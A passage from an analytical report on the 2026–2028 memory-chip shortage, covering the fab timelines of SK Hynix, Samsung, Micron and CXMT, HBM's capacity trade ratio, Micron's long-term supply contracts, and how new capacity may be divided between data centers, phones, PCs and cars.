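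Korean reports use "phase" for both the six cleanrooms and the two buildings that contain them, so the dates for the other five cleanrooms are easy to confuse. Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to open cleanroom at Yongin fab two months early* puts the start-up of the second cleanroom in 2027 and the third in 2028, each a year earlier than planned. 이 gives June 2028 for the "second stage", which appears to be the second building. If so, the two reports don't conflict, and the first building holds the first three cleanrooms.

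Neither report gives the monthly wafer capacity for the end of 2028. If capacity rises steadily from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 to 360,000 in mid-2030, it will reach about 155,000 at the end of 2028. The first three cleanrooms would have room for that many, but SK Hynix may not have bought enough machines by then. Its finance chief told investors in October that the company would put up buildings early but install machines according to demand.

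### Cheongju and the second Yongin fab

SK Hynix's Cheongju campus, about an hour's drive south of Yongin, will add DRAM sooner. The company budgeted more than 20 trillion won for M15X, a fab it built there beside an older NAND fab. TrendForce expected M15X to start in the second half of 2026 at 40,000 wafers a month and rise to about 80,000 in 2027. In October, SK Hynix told investors that the fab would reach full capacity by the end of 2026, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). If "full" means 80,000 wafers a month, the company is ahead of schedule, but it might mean only that all the machines delivered so far are running.

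In August, SK Hynix's board approved two more fabs. A second Yongin fab, Y2, will make DRAM, including HBM, and has a budget of 35.2 trillion won. M17, in Cheongju, will make NAND and has a budget of 19.1 trillion won, according to Song (2026), in *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju*. Neither will ease the shortage before 2029.

| SK Hynix fab | Start of construction | First cleanroom | Months between |
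|---|---|---|---|
| M15X (DRAM) | April 2024 | October 2025 | 18 |
| M17 (NAND) | February 2027 | December 2028 | 22 |
| Y2 (DRAM) | July 2027 | June 2029 | 23 |

SK Hynix gave the M15X start date when it approved the fab in 2024, and the opening date is from Star News Korea (2026). The other dates are planned.

Micron allowed at least two and a half years for the same stage in New York. SK Hynix saves time mainly by having the site ready beforehand. The first phase of Y2's power and water supply was 99% complete in August 2026, almost a year before construction of the fab is due to start. M17 will use land, power and water that the Cheongju campus already has.

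Even in Korea, if M15X reaches full capacity in December 2026, it will have taken 32 months from the start of construction, including 14 after the cleanroom opened. That is still much faster than the five years or more Micron expects in Boise, but M15X was an easier project because it is on a working campus and SK Hynix started it when demand for HBM was already growing fast.

### Samsung is converting NAND lines and building P5

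Samsung has less new DRAM floor space due in 2027 than SK Hynix, so it relies more on its older sites in the short run. At Hwaseong, south of Seoul, it has closed an old NAND fab, moved out the equipment and started to expand DRAM production. Chen (2026), in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*, expected general-purpose DRAM capacity to rise by about 15% by the end of 2026. This is probably the largest single conversion of NAND space during the shortage, and it adds capacity one to two years before the new buildings do.

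Samsung is also installing DRAM lines earlier than planned in P4, the fourth fab at Pyeongtaek, its largest chip campus. TrendForce reported that this could raise DRAM investment for 2027 by around 10,000 wafers a month above earlier estimates.

The larger project is P5, next door. Samsung began main construction in July 2026 and was about six months ahead of its original schedule, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). It is also preparing a twin, P5 Fab 2, before finishing the first. Together they could match the output of Samsung's four existing Pyeongtaek fabs.

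Reports differ on when the machines will arrive. In June, some industry observers expected Samsung to start ordering machines for P5 in the second quarter of 2027 and to invest in capacity equivalent to 150,000 wafers a month that year. A month later, the Korean trade press reported that orders worth more than 10 trillion won were imminent and that Samsung had nearly finished choosing suppliers for the first line (권 (2026), in *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박*).

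SK Hynix's schedule in Yongin gives a rough idea of when Samsung's P5 could produce its first wafers. The company had begun ordering machines by July 2026 and expects its first production wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, about 15 to 17 months later. If Samsung orders in the spring of 2027 and needs as long, P5 will finish its first wafers in the second half of 2028. An order in late 2026 could bring them in the first half of 2028, if the cleanroom is ready.

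Samsung likewise told investors in October that the industry's capital spending would rise sharply in 2027 but would be unlikely to add much to bit output in 2028, because of the long wait between building a fab and making wafers (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). Samsung gains when customers expect a long shortage, but its forecast is consistent with the equipment dates.

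Samsung has expanded HBM production mostly by using more of its DRAM for it. According to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026), its HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and it plans to begin volume production of the next version, HBM4E, in the first half of 2027. Samsung hasn't said how many wafers this will take. Its HBM4E chips are larger and need more layers of metal wiring than its HBM4 chips, so the same fab will produce fewer of them.

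The company planned to spend 76.8 trillion won on its chip business in 2026, or about $58 billion at late October exchange rates. That is twice what Micron spent in fiscal 2026, but it also covers factories, including one in Texas, that make processors for other companies.

### What the trillion-dollar Korean plans contain

On June 29, 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix announced far larger totals. Samsung's was about $1.72 trillion, according to *Samsung commits KRW2,655 trillion to future industries* (Chen, 2026). SK Hynix's was 1,100 trillion won, or about $710 billion, to be spent "over the coming decades", according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026). The fab schedules are a much better guide than these sums to when memory supply will grow.

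Song (2026), in *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*, gives the breakdown for SK Hynix:

| Location | Trillion won | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Yongin | 600 | Four fabs and their equipment |
| Cheongju | 100 | The M17 NAND fab and HBM packaging |
| Southwest | 400 | A new memory cluster |

SK Hynix wants to finish the building for its fourth Yongin fab by 2033 instead of 2045, and will add machines gradually afterward. Song (2026) reported in *SK hynix's Kwak No-jeong* that of the 100 trillion won for Cheongju, 80 trillion is for M17 and 20 trillion is for a packaging plant. The board has approved only 19.1 trillion won for M17 so far, about a quarter of its eventual cost. That share is within the 20 to 40% that VerWey estimates for the shell of a typical fab, which suggests that most of the remaining money is for machines SK Hynix hasn't yet decided to buy.

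SK Hynix has approved about 85 trillion won for these three projects, which include the first Yongin fab and Y2. That is about 8% of the 1,100 trillion won, and the company has said it will adjust the size and timing of the rest to market conditions.

The southwestern plan is the least definite. Samsung and SK Hynix each promised to build two fabs there, at a combined cost of $518 billion, but gave no completion dates, according to PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest 518 billion in chip plants*. Samsung chose the city of Gwangju, where one suggested site is a military air base that has yet to move. SK Hynix had yet to agree on a location with the government. The region has few large factories, and the government wants to develop it, so the companies had political as well as commercial reasons for the promise.

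Much of Samsung's total isn't for memory. Samsung plans six fabs in its own part of Yongin and has moved their completion date from 2047 to 2040. TrendForce reported that the company aims to open the first fab in 2029 and will probably use it to make processors for customers. At its 2026 rate of spending on chips, Samsung would need about 35 years to spend 2,655 trillion won.

### CXMT is growing, but with older machines

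CXMT, based in Hefei, China, is the fourth-largest DRAM maker. It had 10% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, according to *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter was 9%. The small difference may come from how the figures were compiled, so it doesn't show that CXMT is shrinking.

CXMT has plenty of money to expand after selling shares to the public in July. TechNews, a Taiwanese news site, reported that the sale raised 57.9 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. That is about twice the figure given the week before in *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026). The target of 350,000 wafers a month would be about 16% of the implied world total of 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month in late 2025. CXMT's share of revenue is smaller than that,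 partly because it makes fewer bits per wafer than its rivals and sells little of the most expensive memory.

In the longer term, CXMT wants 30% of the DRAM market by 2030 and plans a sixth large fab, but limited access to advanced machines is holding it back (Shilov, 2026, *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*). If DRAM demand grows by 19% a year, as the research firm Omdia forecasts, the market will roughly double in four years. To reach 30%, CXMT would then have to sell six to seven times as much memory as it does now, assuming its share of bits is similar to its share of revenue. In August, it was also in early talks to fund a second large fab in Beijing (Leong, 2026, *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage*). Even if CXMT built that fab as fast as Korean companies build theirs, it would add little to the memory supply before 2029.

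The United States has restricted exports of machines for advanced Chinese memory fabs since October 2022. The original rules covered DRAM at 18 nanometers or below and NAND with 128 or more layers. The Dutch government hasn't allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. CXMT can make modern memory without EUV, as Micron did until its 1-gamma node. But it needs more machines and floor space for each wafer than rivals that use EUV, and the gap will widen as they use EUV for more layers.

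One way around the American limits is to buy Chinese machines. Li (2026) reports in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* that CXMT was speeding up its tests of these machines in September while also moving into server memory. Replacing many machines at once could lower yields for a while. Industry sources told TechNews that the effect on world supply would depend on yields and demand as well as on how quickly CXMT could build.

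### Do Chinese chips reach foreign buyers?

CXMT's chips are good enough for expensive phones. *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (China Daily, 2026) reports that CXMT supplied the LPDDR6, the newest low-power DRAM, for a flagship phone that was among the first to use it. Chinese phone brands sell many of their phones abroad, so CXMT's memory can reach foreign users.

How much CXMT sells to foreign phone and PC makers is less certain. These companies have good reason to test its chips during a shortage, but those that sell to the American government or depend on American goodwill also have to consider the political risk. Apple reportedly considered using YMTC's NAND in iPhones in 2022 but dropped the idea after opposition in Washington.

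Foreign buyers can benefit even if they never buy from CXMT. When a Chinese phone maker switches to CXMT, it leaves more Korean and American chips for everyone else. The effect is smaller if those chips go to AI data centers instead of phones.

YMTC, the leading Chinese NAND maker, faces tighter restrictions. In December 2022, the United States put it on a trade blacklist that requires its American suppliers to get a license. In 2025, YMTC set up a company to build a third fab in Wuhan. Its NAND could ease the shortage of storage chips, which Samsung's conversions have made worse, but won't add to DRAM supply.

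### How much DRAM capacity could be running by the end of 2028?

The table adds up the Korean projects and compares them with Micron's. It shows the possible increase in DRAM wafers a month since the start of 2026. **These are rough estimates, not company forecasts.**

| Project | Status in early December 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X | Nearly fully equipped | 80,000 | 80,000 |
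| Samsung Hwaseong | Converting and equipping | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Samsung P4 | Adding machines | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| SK Hynix Yongin 1 | Under construction, first machines ordered | 20,000 | 20,000–155,000 |
| Samsung P5 | Under construction | 0 | 0–150,000 |
| **Korean total** | | **185,000** | **185,000–470,000** |
| Micron, Tongluo and Idaho 1 | Converting; under construction | 83,000 | 150,000 |

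Some of these numbers rest on assumptions:

- **Hwaseong:** Samsung doesn't publish its wafer capacity. The estimate takes 15% of an assumed 500,000 wafers a month of general-purpose DRAM. If the 15% applies only to Hwaseong, the increase is much smaller.
- **P4:** The only available figure is the recent addition to Samsung's plans, so the real increase is probably larger.
- **Yongin and P5:** The low figures for 2028 include only machines SK Hynix had ordered by July. The high ones assume that Yongin grows steadily toward its 2030 target and that Samsung gets all 150,000 wafers of P5 capacity running within the year, which is optimistic.
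- **Micron:** The estimate gives Tongluo the 50,000 wafers Powerchip could make there and uses the earlier hypothetical fab of 100,000 wafers for Idaho. Micron has published neither figure.

About 165,000 of the Korean wafers come from sites that already have machines or are receiving them. Up to 305,000 more depend on buildings still under construction. Fabs that the companies have only announced or are still preparing, such as Y2, P5 Fab 2 and the southwestern sites, add nothing by the end of 2028. CXMT would add to the total, but its 350,000-wafer target has no firm date and includes what it already makes.

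By the end of 2027, Samsung and SK Hynix together would have added about 2.2 times as much capacity as Micron. A year later, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.1. The two companies together earn about 3.2 times as much DRAM revenue as Micron, so even at the high end they would be expanding only about as much as Micron relative to their current size.

Sources also disagree about SK Hynix's existing capacity. TrendForce put its June capacity at about 550,000 wafers a month, including 200,000 in Wuxi, China, and expected about 1 million by 2030 or 2031. SemiMedia gives 550,000 as the total once M15X is running. If SemiMedia is right, adding Yongin's 360,000 brings the total to about 910,000, since M15X is already counted. Yongin's size is also uncertain. Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won* describes the first fab as equal to six M15X lines,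 which would be 480,000 wafers a month at 80,000 each.

Including Micron, the increases in the table total 335,000 to 620,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. That is 15 to 28% of world capacity in late 2025, or about 5 to 8% a year over three years. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects demand for DRAM bits to grow by around 25% in 2027 alone. Even if growth slowed to Omdia's 19% a year, the makers would need to get about 10% more bits from each wafer every year to keep up at the high end of the capacity range, and about 14% more at the low end.

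## Will the new capacity go to AI memory or to phones and PCs?

Data centers will probably get most of the new capacity, much of it as ordinary server memory rather than HBM. Large phone and PC makers can secure some of the rest with long contracts, as several carmakers' suppliers have done. Small PC companies and people who buy memory in shops have the weakest claim. Micron hasn't said how it will divide the output of its new fabs, and it can change the split after they open.

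### How a maker moves wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made from the same kind of wafer on most of the same machines. The chips have different designs, so the maker has to choose between them when it starts a wafer. An HBM chip needs room for its vertical wires and for a much wider connection to the chips around it, and it cannot be used in a laptop afterward. A maker that wants more DDR5 and less HBM has to start DDR5 wafers in place of HBM wafers, and the extra DDR5 comes out about three months later.

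Switching from DDR5 to HBM is harder because the maker also needs machines to etch the vertical wires and stack the chips, and customers have to approve the stacks. Micron's Singapore packaging plant will ease this limit when it opens, months before the Boise factory starts to add wafers.

Micron makes HBM4 on an older process node than its newest chips for phones, PCs and servers, but it will make HBM4E on 1-gamma, the same node as those chips. HBM and phone memory will then compete for the same production lines.

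### Why HBM uses three times as much capacity

HBM needs three times as much manufacturing capacity per bit as DDR5, a difference Micron calls the trade ratio. When the company introduced the figure in 2024, it compared HBM3E with DDR5 made on the same node, so the ratio doesn't come from HBM using older technology.

Micron doesn't break the ratio down, but it has two well-known causes. The vertical wires and wide connections make each chip larger, so fewer fit on a wafer. Makers also lose more chips during stacking. In 2024, TrendForce estimated that an HBM chip was 35 to 45% larger than a DDR5 chip with the same capacity, and that HBM yields were 20 to 30% lower.

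The midpoints of those estimates account for a ratio of about 1.9 (1.4 ÷ 0.75). The rest may come from chips that work but are too slow for HBM, and from the wafers used for base chips. TrendForce's estimates may also be too low for the stacks that makers are selling now.

Micron told investors in December 2025 that the ratio rises with each generation of HBM. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E, and the extra connections take up more room on the chip. Stacks are also getting taller, so losses compound over more layers. Customers want more speed too, and fewer chips pass testing at higher speeds. Micron's HBM4 moves more than 11 gigabits a second over each connection.

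### What this does to the total supply of bits

As a hypothetical example, suppose the industry has 100 units of wafer capacity, each of which can make one unit of ordinary DRAM bits, and HBM needs three times as much capacity per bit. If 30 units of capacity go to HBM, they yield 10 units of HBM bits. The other 70 yield 70 units of ordinary DRAM bits, so total output is 80, a fifth less than if the industry made no HBM.

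| Case | Capacity used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM bits | HBM bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No HBM | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 units go to HBM | 30 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Same HBM output, ratio of 4 to 1 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 new units, all for HBM | 50 | 70 | 16.7 | 86.7 |
| 20 new units, same split as before | 36 | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| 20 new units, all for ordinary DRAM | 30 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

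The last three cases use a ratio of 3 to 1. In each, the industry builds 20% more capacity, and total bits rise by 8 to 25%, depending on what the new fabs make. If all the new capacity goes to HBM, buyers of ordinary DRAM get no extra supply.

A higher trade ratio can hurt them even if AI companies don't ask for any more HBM. At 4 to 1, the same 10 units of HBM take up 40 units of capacity, and ordinary DRAM output falls by a seventh.

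The starting figure of 30 units is an assumption, and Micron doesn't publish its own split. The effect has the same direction for any starting figure, as long as the trade ratio is above one.

### Servers also use ordinary DRAM

Wafers kept for ordinary DRAM may still supply data centers, as low-power memory as well as DDR5. Micron's low-power server modules use a third as much electricity as DDR modules, and in December 2025 the company was sending customers samples of a 192-gigabyte version. With these modules, one rack of servers can hold more than 50 terabytes of low-power DRAM. Micron also reported that 59% of flagship phones sold in the third quarter of 2025 had 12 gigabytes. A rack with 50 terabytes therefore uses as much memory as about 4,200 of those phones (50,000 ÷ 12).

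By June 2026, these modules were in high-volume production. They may compete with phones for supply more directly than HBM does, because they use the same type of memory as phones.

Micron expected data centers to receive more than twice as many bits of DRAM and NAND in 2026 as in 2024, according to the transcript *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*. As a rough comparison, the whole DRAM market should grow by about half over the same two years, based on Micron's figures of a little over 20% for 2025 and about 25% for 2026.

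Suppose data centers bought 40% of all DRAM bits in 2024 and the doubling holds for DRAM alone. For every 100 bits sold in 2024, the industry would sell about 152 in 2026. Data centers would go from 40 to 80, taking about three-quarters of the growth. Everyone else would go from 60 to 72, an increase of only about 10% a year. If data centers already bought half of all DRAM in 2024, other buyers would get almost none of the growth.

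Data center customers have had to ration memory too. Micron said in June that server makers were putting slightly less memory into each machine than it had expected, so that they could ship more machines. A cloud company short of memory would presumably buy more ordinary DRAM as soon as a new fab produced it.

### Customers with contracts come first

Micron's strategic customer agreements will determine who gets a large part of its output through 2030. Memory makers used to negotiate volumes and prices with big customers every quarter or year, and either side could back out when market conditions changed. The new take-or-pay agreements, which Micron first announced in June 2026, commit both sides for years.

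| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum commitments | About $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Deposits and other financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Share of Micron's business | About 20% of DRAM volume and a third of NAND volume | More than 35% of expected revenue through 2030 |

Most of the agreements run for five years, but those with car industry customers generally last three. Micron expects such agreements to cover at least half of its revenue once it has signed all the ones it wants.

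The largest agreements set a floor and a ceiling on the price. For existing products, the ceiling is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The floor is low enough to give customers some relief if prices fall, but Micron says its gross margin at that price would still be well above that of the best quarter in any past boom. For new products, such as later versions of HBM, the two sides negotiate a higher price.

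Some of the agreements have no price limits, although Fortune (2026) described the pricing terms as rigid. By September, Micron expected about a quarter of its revenue from the agreements to come from prices that the two sides would renegotiate periodically at market rates, according to 鲍奕龙. Anyone who negotiates a new price now also starts from a higher market price than the first customers did.

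Customers put up the first $22 billion as about $18 billion in cash deposits and about $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron can use the deposits now and will return most of them in the second half of the contracts. Until then, they work like a loan for building fabs, possibly an interest-free one, and make it expensive for a customer to back out.

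The $150 billion is what customers must pay if they take only the minimum volumes at the minimum prices. It excludes agreements without a set price or price range, and Micron expects to earn well over the minimum. Micron expected revenue of about $61.5 billion in the quarter after September, so the minimum equals roughly two and a half quarters of sales at that rate, spread over more than four years.

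### Who has signed

Micron hasn't named the customers. It said in June that four of the first 16 agreements were with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller customers from the car industry. Fortune called the four largest "hyperscalers", meaning companies that run the biggest cloud data centers.

That may be right, but Micron didn't use the word. It said the 16 agreements covered the data center, consumer and automotive markets. Since the nine smaller ones are all for cars, any agreement for consumer devices must be among the other seven. If the four largest customers are all cloud companies, the consumer agreements are either with medium-sized firms or with a cloud company that also sells phones or laptops.

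The nine car industry agreements show that a customer doesn't have to be huge to get one. They are probably weaker evidence about phones and PCs, because Micron has singled out the car industry as an important sector. Car industry suppliers also need small volumes of each chip for many years, which a memory maker can promise without giving up much capacity.

### What is left for everyone else

By the end of September, customers had committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027. This figure probably includes both the strategic agreements and shorter deals, such as the contracts Micron had signed for most of its 2027 HBM.

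When Micron promises part of its supply to some customers, the other buyers bear the whole shortage. Suppose customers want 130 units of memory and Micron can make 100. If Micron divided them in proportion to demand, everyone would get 77% of what they wanted. If it has promised 75 units, or 75% of its output, and delivers them in full, the remaining buyers want 55 units and get 25, or 45%. The numbers other than the 75% are invented, but a small PC maker without a contract is in this position.

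A buyer without a contract can still get chips by paying more. DRAM prices kept rising after the second quarter of 2026, so the market price is now above the ceiling in many contracts. Micron earns more on chips it sells outside those contracts, which gives it a reason to deliver only the agreed volumes to contract customers and keep the rest for buyers who can afford the market price.

Micron told investors in September that most of its current talks were about 2028, so customers are already negotiating for chips from Boise. In June, the company said that customers valued its plans for American supply and that its agreements with them reflected this. Many of the chips from Boise may therefore be sold before the site reaches volume production.

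### Why phone and PC makers may lose out

Memory shipments from Micron's mobile and PC unit fell in the quarters that ended in late November 2025 and late May 2026, though higher prices raised its revenue both times. In the quarter that ended in early September, it was the only one of Micron's four units whose shipments fell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. That quarter had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so the unit's shipments per week fell more steeply than its quarterly total.

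The table shows how revenue shifted over Micron's 2026 fiscal year. The cloud memory unit sells to the largest cloud companies and also handles HBM. The core data center unit sells to other server customers and handles data center SSDs.

| Quarter ended | Cloud memory | Core data center | Mobile and PC | Automotive and embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $5.3 billion (39%) | $2.4 billion (17%) | $4.3 billion (31%) | $1.7 billion (13%) |
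| February 2026 | $7.7 billion (32%) | $5.7 billion (24%) | $7.7 billion (32%) | $2.7 billion (11%) |
| May 2026 | $13.8 billion (33%) | $11.5 billion (28%) | $11.5 billion (28%) | $4.6 billion (11%) |
| September 2026 | $16.3 billion (30%) | $18.0 billion (33%) | $13.1 billion (24%) | $6.8 billion (13%) |

The September figures come from 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. In that quarter, revenue grew 56% in the core data center unit and 47% in the automotive unit, but only 14% in the mobile and PC unit. Most of the shift went to the core data center unit, while the cloud memory unit, which includes HBM, ended the year with a smaller share of revenue than it started with.

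Micron expected unit sales of both phones and PCs to fall by 10% or more in 2026. Phone and PC makers raised their prices because memory had become so expensive, so people bought fewer devices and the makers needed fewer chips. Falling shipments therefore don't prove that Micron turned these makers away. The shortage led to the decline either way, since some of Micron's customers would have bought more at the old prices, but Micron's choices may explain only part of it.

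Micron says it concentrates on premium phones and PCs, where demand has held up and each device uses more memory. In June, one leading phone maker was starting to use Micron's 1-gamma low-power DRAM in large volumes. Makers of cheap phones are less able to absorb a price rise because memory makes up a larger share of their production costs.

Storage has also shifted toward data centers. In the September quarter, data center SSDs brought in more than two-thirds of Micron's NAND revenue, and phones, PCs, cars and everything else made up the rest.

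### The end of Crucial and the cuts to module makers

Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, which had sold memory modules and SSDs to PC owners for almost 30 years. Deliveries to shops were due to end in February 2026. The company said it wanted to improve supply for larger, strategic customers in faster-growing markets.

Micron kept all of its capacity when it closed Crucial, and the chips that used to go into Crucial products now go to other customers, some of whom make PCs. But people who want to add memory to an old computer have lost one of the few brands owned by a chipmaker.

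Most other retail brands belong to module makers such as Kingston, Corsair and Adata. They buy chips from companies like Micron, mount them on circuit boards and sell the modules to shops and small PC builders. In late 2025, the Taiwanese trade press reported that memory makers were delivering only 35 to 40% of what module makers and smaller PC companies had ordered, compared with about 70% for the biggest cloud companies.

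Inflated orders may make the treatment look more unequal than it was, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because cloud companies had the same reason to order too much. Module makers are poorly placed in any shortage because they often buy from quarter to quarter, can seldom put down billions in deposits, and add little that a chipmaker couldn't do itself. Chinese chips may help some of them.

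### Do higher margins favor phones over HBM?

The best argument that consumers will get some of the new capacity is that Micron now makes a lot of money on ordinary DRAM. In spring 2025, its cloud memory unit had by far the highest gross margin. Within a year, the mobile and PC unit had overtaken it.

| Quarter ended | Cloud memory | Core data center | Mobile and PC | Automotive and embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
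| May 2025 | 58% | 38% | 24% | 26% |
| November 2025 | 66% | 51% | 54% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 74% | 74% | 79% | 68% |
| May 2026 | 83% | 87% | 87% | 79% |

Tom's Hardware found that Micron's mobile and PC unit had an operating margin of 88% in the September quarter. The core data center unit reached 85%, the automotive unit 79% and the cloud memory unit 76%. Operating margins also account for research and other running costs.

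The cloud memory unit sells other memory besides HBM, so its margin isn't HBM's margin. But Micron's own comments also suggest that HBM has a lower margin than ordinary DRAM. It said in September that its 2027 HBM contracts had much higher prices than those for 2026, and that this would narrow the gap between the two margins. Higher HBM prices can narrow the gap only if HBM's margin is the lower one.

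But a company with a full cleanroom should care about profit per wafer, and a product with a lower margin can earn just as much per wafer. Suppose a wafer of DDR5 sells for $100 and costs $13 to make, for a profit of $87 and a margin of 87%. A wafer of HBM holds a third as many bits and, with stacking and testing, might cost twice as much to make, or $26. It would have to sell for $113 to earn the same $87. The buyer would then pay about 3.4 times as much per bit as for DDR5, and the margin would be 77%. In this hypothetical case, Micron would have no financial reason to prefer either product, even though their margins are 10 points apart.

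HBM's lower margin is therefore weak evidence that Micron will move wafers away from it. The 2027 price increase makes such a move even less likely.

In the May quarter, Micron's core data center unit had the same 87% gross margin as its mobile and PC unit, so the margins don't show that Micron would rather sell to phone and PC makers. High prices for ordinary DRAM give Micron a reason to make more of it, but server customers will pay about as much as phone makers, often for similar chips, and are more likely to want a larger volume next year.

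Some consumer companies can afford the higher prices. On Micron's analyst call in June, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said Apple had signaled that it would pay full price for memory and pass the cost on to its customers, which he had never heard from the company before. If his reading of Apple's remarks is right, Apple will be able to get memory for iPhones by paying more, even if makers of cheaper phones cannot.

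### What Micron's HBM target allows

In reply to Reitzes, a Micron executive said the company divides its capacity with the goal of matching its share of the HBM market to its share of the DRAM market over time, according to the transcript *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*. The executive added that Micron wanted to supply every part of the market and liked having a mix of customers. The two units outside the data center business brought in almost 40% of Micron's revenue at the time.

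The target protects ordinary DRAM somewhat. If Micron has about a fifth of the DRAM market, it aims for about a fifth of the HBM market, and it won't become an HBM company. But the target doesn't limit how much HBM Micron makes. Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM through 2028. If that happens, it will have to move a larger part of its capacity to HBM just to keep its share.

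In the earlier example, HBM took 30 of 100 units of capacity. Suppose that in one year HBM output grows by 40%, capacity grows by 8% and newer nodes put 10% more bits on each wafer. HBM then needs about 38 units, and the other 70 produce about 77 units of ordinary DRAM, up 10% from 70. Servers, phones, PCs and cars all compete for that supply. The 8% is at the upper end of the previous section's estimate for yearly capacity growth, and a rising trade ratio would leave less capacity for ordinary DRAM.

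The assumed 40% growth rate is based on Micron's December 2025 forecast that HBM revenue would grow by about 40% a year through 2028. If HBM prices rise, the number of bits sold will grow more slowly than revenue, which would leave more capacity for ordinary DRAM.

### Cars and industry have a separate supply

Carmakers and industrial companies are better placed than most PC owners to get memory from the new capacity, because Micron's Manassas factory makes older memory for them that AI companies have little use for. Micron's automotive and embedded unit shipped more memory in both the November and May quarters, while the mobile and PC unit shipped less.

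Many newer cars, however, will need DDR5 or newer low-power DRAM, which is made on the same production lines as memory for phones and servers. A car that can steer and brake for itself under a driver's supervision has more than five times as much memory and storage as an average car. Micron expected such cars to make up over 20% of the market in 2026 and over 40% by 2030.

### Will Boise make memory only for AI?

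After Micron closed Crucial, some commentators concluded that only AI companies would benefit from its new fabs. Press reports in February 2026 seemed to support this, describing the Boise fabs as plants that would make DRAM for HBM.

Micron disputes that it has abandoned consumers. Moore, the marketing executive, told Zuhair in the interview about the Boise schedule that the company still serves consumers through other channels, mainly PC and phone makers. In September, Micron said its fabs in Virginia, Idaho and New York would supply DDR, low-power DRAM and HBM to customers including PC, phone and car makers, according to the translated transcript published by 鲍奕龙.

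Both accounts of Boise can be true. A leading-edge DRAM fab can make chips for both HBM and laptops, and Micron's statement gives no percentages, so a fab that sent 90% of its wafers to data centers would still fit the description. Moore's point about channels is fair, because far more people get their memory inside a new device than buy it as a module. But the mobile and PC unit had not been shipping more memory, which weakens the point, and its share of revenue has since fallen to 24%.

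The product mix in Boise also matters less than the mix across all of Micron's fabs. If Boise makes chips for HBM, Micron can use its lines in Taiwan and Japan for DDR5 and phone memory. A phone maker with a contract could then get more chips without receiving any made in Boise. But if Micron keeps its Asian HBM lines running as well, the phone maker gains nothing, even if the new fab opens on time.

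## Are memory makers choosing to build slowly?

Memory makers chose to build slowly after they lost money in 2023, which helped cause the 2026 shortage. By late 2026, all three big makers were putting up new buildings and spending far more, so physical limits explain more of the delay. A group of American buyers alleges that the makers agreed to restrict supply. A federal judge allowed their lawsuit to proceed in November, but the buyers have not yet proved their claims.

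### Why memory makers build too much and then too little

Most of the cost of a memory chip comes from the fab, which the company has to pay for whether or not it runs the machines. Suppose a chip costs $3, of which $2 pays for the fab and $1 for materials, power and other running costs. If the price falls to $1.50, the maker loses $1.50 on every chip. If it stops production, it loses $2 for every chip it would have made, so it keeps going. Its rivals face the same choice, so they keep producing too, and the glut continues.

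Slow construction makes price swings larger. High prices lead every maker to start new fabs at about the same time, and the chips reach the market together years later, when demand may have cooled. Prices then collapse, the makers stop building, and the next shortage begins.

Micron's results for the last slump show how quickly this can happen.

| Fiscal year | Revenue, billions of dollars | Net profit or loss | Capital spending |
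|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30.8 | +8.7 | 12.0 |
| 2023 | 15.5 | −5.8 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 25.1 | +0.8 | 8.1 |

In the worst quarter, which ended in early March 2023, Micron lost $2.3 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion. Its chips cost more to make than they sold for, and it wrote down its unsold inventory by $1.4 billion. Among its rivals, SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023, and Samsung's chip business had an operating loss of 14.9 trillion won.

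The makers responded by cutting production and delaying new fabs. Samsung stopped work on P5, its next Pyeongtaek fab, in early 2024 and did not decide to resume until November 2025. This may be the clearest case of a maker choosing to build slowly. Without that pause of almost two years, P5 could have been making chips by 2027, instead of 2028 at the earliest.

The losses explain caution in 2023 and 2024 better than they would explain caution now. In the summer of 2026, Micron's operations brought in as much cash in two weeks as the company lost in all of fiscal 2023.

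### Why buyers suspect the makers of holding back

Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter ending September 2026. In most industries, when sellers earn that much, one of them expands to take business from the others, and margins fall. In DRAM, only three companies are large enough to make much difference to supply, and they have repeatedly promised investors that they will be "disciplined" about new capacity.

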